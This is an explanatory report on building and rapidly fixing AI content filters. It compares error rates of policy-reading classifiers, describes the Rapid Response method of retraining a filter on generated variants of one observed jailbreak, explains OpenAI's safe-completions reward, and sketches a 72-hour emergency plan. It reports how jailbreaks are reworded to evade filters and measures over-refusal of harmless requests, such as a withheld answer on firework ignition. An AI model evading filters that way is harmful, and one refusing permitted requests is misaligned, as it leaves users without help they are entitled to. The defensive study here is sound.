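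Filters clearly handle unfamiliar rules better when they read the policy. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) compared filters on DynaBench, a test with custom rules. Two filters with fixed categories caught only about 2% of violations. DynaGuard-8B, which reads the rules, caught 68.9%, and the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of acceptable conversations. On the paper's own test of AI agents' actions, DynaGuard-8B caught 73% of violations but wrongly flagged about 45% of acceptable cases. A filter that works for conversations may therefore fail badly when a developer hurriedly applies it to something else.

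Several 2026 experiments compare a crude filter with a more careful one and report both error rates for each. *PolicyGuard* (2026) stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, and its test compares a single line with a full written policy. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares an untuned model with a calibrated filter. The tests differ, so each system's two rows can be compared only with each other.

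| Filter | Harmful or forbidden requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *PolicyGuard*, one-line policy | 39.9% | 1.6% |
| *PolicyGuard*, full policy | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| *COGNIT-Guard*, untuned model | 15.4% | 35.7% |
| *COGNIT-Guard*, calibrated filter | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Pal and colleagues, general description | 25.0% | About 3.7% |
| Pal and colleagues, revised list of permitted uses | 4.7% | About 3.7% |

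The crude filters all missed more harmful requests, but only the untuned model in *COGNIT-Guard* also blocked many more harmless ones. The one-line version of *PolicyGuard* blocked slightly fewer harmless requests than the full policy did. If these filters resemble what a developer would write in a hurry, rushing more reliably makes a model comply with harmful requests than refuse harmless ones. However, nobody in these experiments faced a fine for misses, which would give developers a reason to lower the threshold for blocking.

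The policy helped because of its content, not its length. *PolicyGuard* replaced the full policy with irrelevant text of similar length, and the filter then missed 40.8% of forbidden requests and wrongly blocked 13.8% of harmless ones. So a developer needs time to decide what the policy should permit and forbid, even if writing it down takes only minutes.

These results come mostly from developers testing their own systems, and some of the tests are small. The calibrated filter's 0.4% error rate, for example, is one mistake in 238 harmless requests. A team could plausibly write a policy in half a day and test and revise it in another half day.

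### Learning from one observed attack

A policy works best when staff can describe the problem. If they have only an example of a trick that got past the safeguards, they can have a language model write many similar examples and train a filter on those.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on six kinds of jailbreak, or ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. For each kind, they took one successful attack and had a language model generate roughly 1,000 variations aimed at different harmful goals. They then retrained an existing input filter on the variations and on ordinary user requests, and set its threshold so that the system would refuse about as many harmless requests as before.

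The retrained filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by an average of 99.6% across three chatbots. Because attackers adapt, the team also tried altered versions, such as ones with a different code or misspelled words, and their success rate fell by 93.6%. Without the variations, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the team used the full number. Filters made of simple text patterns worked well against similar attacks but did worse on altered ones.

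Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test may understate how often the filter would refuse such requests in deployment. The test requests came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from which its moderation tools had removed inappropriate material, so it probably contains few of the borderline questions that a filter is most likely to refuse. The team also used WildChat requests to adjust the filter, and suspected that this partly explained the small increase.

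Peng and colleagues measured how many examples each method needed, not how long a company would take to find the attack, retrain the filter and release it safely. In June 2026, Anthropic took 18 days after Fable 5's suspension to produce a new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method also relies on each failure being fairly minor. If one successful attack could help someone build a biological weapon, even learning from it quickly may not prevent the harm.

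### Answering the safe part

A model can sometimes give a partial answer instead of refusing. If someone asks how car thieves work, it can explain in general terms without giving instructions for stealing a particular car. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, which OpenAI calls "safe completions" and used to train GPT-5.

The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a limited answer, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. In the next stage, other models score each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is:

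r = h × s

Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A limited answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety gets 0.54, so training favours it.

The OpenAI team trained two otherwise identical models, one with ordinary refusal training and one with safe completions. Human raters then compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. The raters judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. A comparison between GPT-5 and the older o3 gave similar results, but those models also differ in other ways.

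The remaining mistakes were milder too. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on clearly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

These results don't give a rate of over-refusal. A limited answer can be an over-refusal if the request was harmless. One prompt was a request for the electrical details of igniting material used in fireworks. GPT-5 left out the figures and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. That may be the right policy for a public chatbot, but a licensed technician would have to look elsewhere.

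Safe completions require retraining, so a developer can't add them within hours. A developer could add a similar instruction to the system prompt that quickly, and this seems plausible, though the OpenAI experiment didn't test it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers, to make refusals more constructive. The method is designed not to change which requests the model refuses, so it should make wrongful refusals more useful but not rarer.

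### What companies have tried under pressure

No published case tests any of these practices under a fixed legal deadline and reports both error rates. The closest is Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, but Anthropic was responding to export controls with no announced end date, and it did not report how often its new classifier flagged harmless coding requests.

Companies have used rollback and quick system prompt changes in real emergencies caused by bad publicity, and silent trials, gradual release and policy-reading filters in ordinary operation. Expiry dates and ready-made paired test sets are sensible precautions, but there is no comparable record of them working in an emergency.

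### An illustrative 72-hour plan

Suppose a home-repair chatbot has told landlords how to secretly disable their tenants' carbon monoxide alarms, and a regulator gives the company 72 hours to fix the problem. The company already has a large test set and can run filters silently. The plan below is an untested illustration.

| Hours | Work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **0–4** | Reproduce the fault in every app and language and through the API; try the previous version | Roll back if the previous version lacks the fault |
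| **4–10** | If the fault remains, write a narrow rule that expires in 14 days; run the ready-made test set | Release the rule, or narrow it if refusals jump |
| **10–24** | Write 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless lookalikes; test the rule on both | Correct the rule |
| **24–48** | Write a fuller policy and run it silently on all requests, with the rule still on; read 200 disagreements | Revise the policy or its threshold |
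| **48–60** | Give 5% of users the new filter in place of the rule | Extend it, or return those users to the rule |
| **60–72** | Extend the new filter in steps; send the regulator both error rates and a date for the durable fix | Keep the rule wherever the new filter isn't ready |

The harmless lookalikes would include questions about changing an alarm's battery, testing it or stopping it from chirping. Refusing these could be dangerous, since a tenant who can't stop the chirping may take the alarm down. At two minutes each, the 600 new prompts would take 20 hours, so three people could write them in a day. Three hundred harmless prompts are enough to detect a rise in over-refusal from 0.5% to 5%, but smaller rises would probably go unnoticed.

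The 5% release is the weakest step. If the chatbot gets a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is about carbon monoxide alarms, users in the 5% release would ask only about 25 questions about alarms in 12 hours. That could reveal a filter that blocks nearly all such questions, but would probably miss a filter that blocks 2% of them. Staff would have to keep measuring refusals after the deadline, while the temporary rule was still easy to restore.
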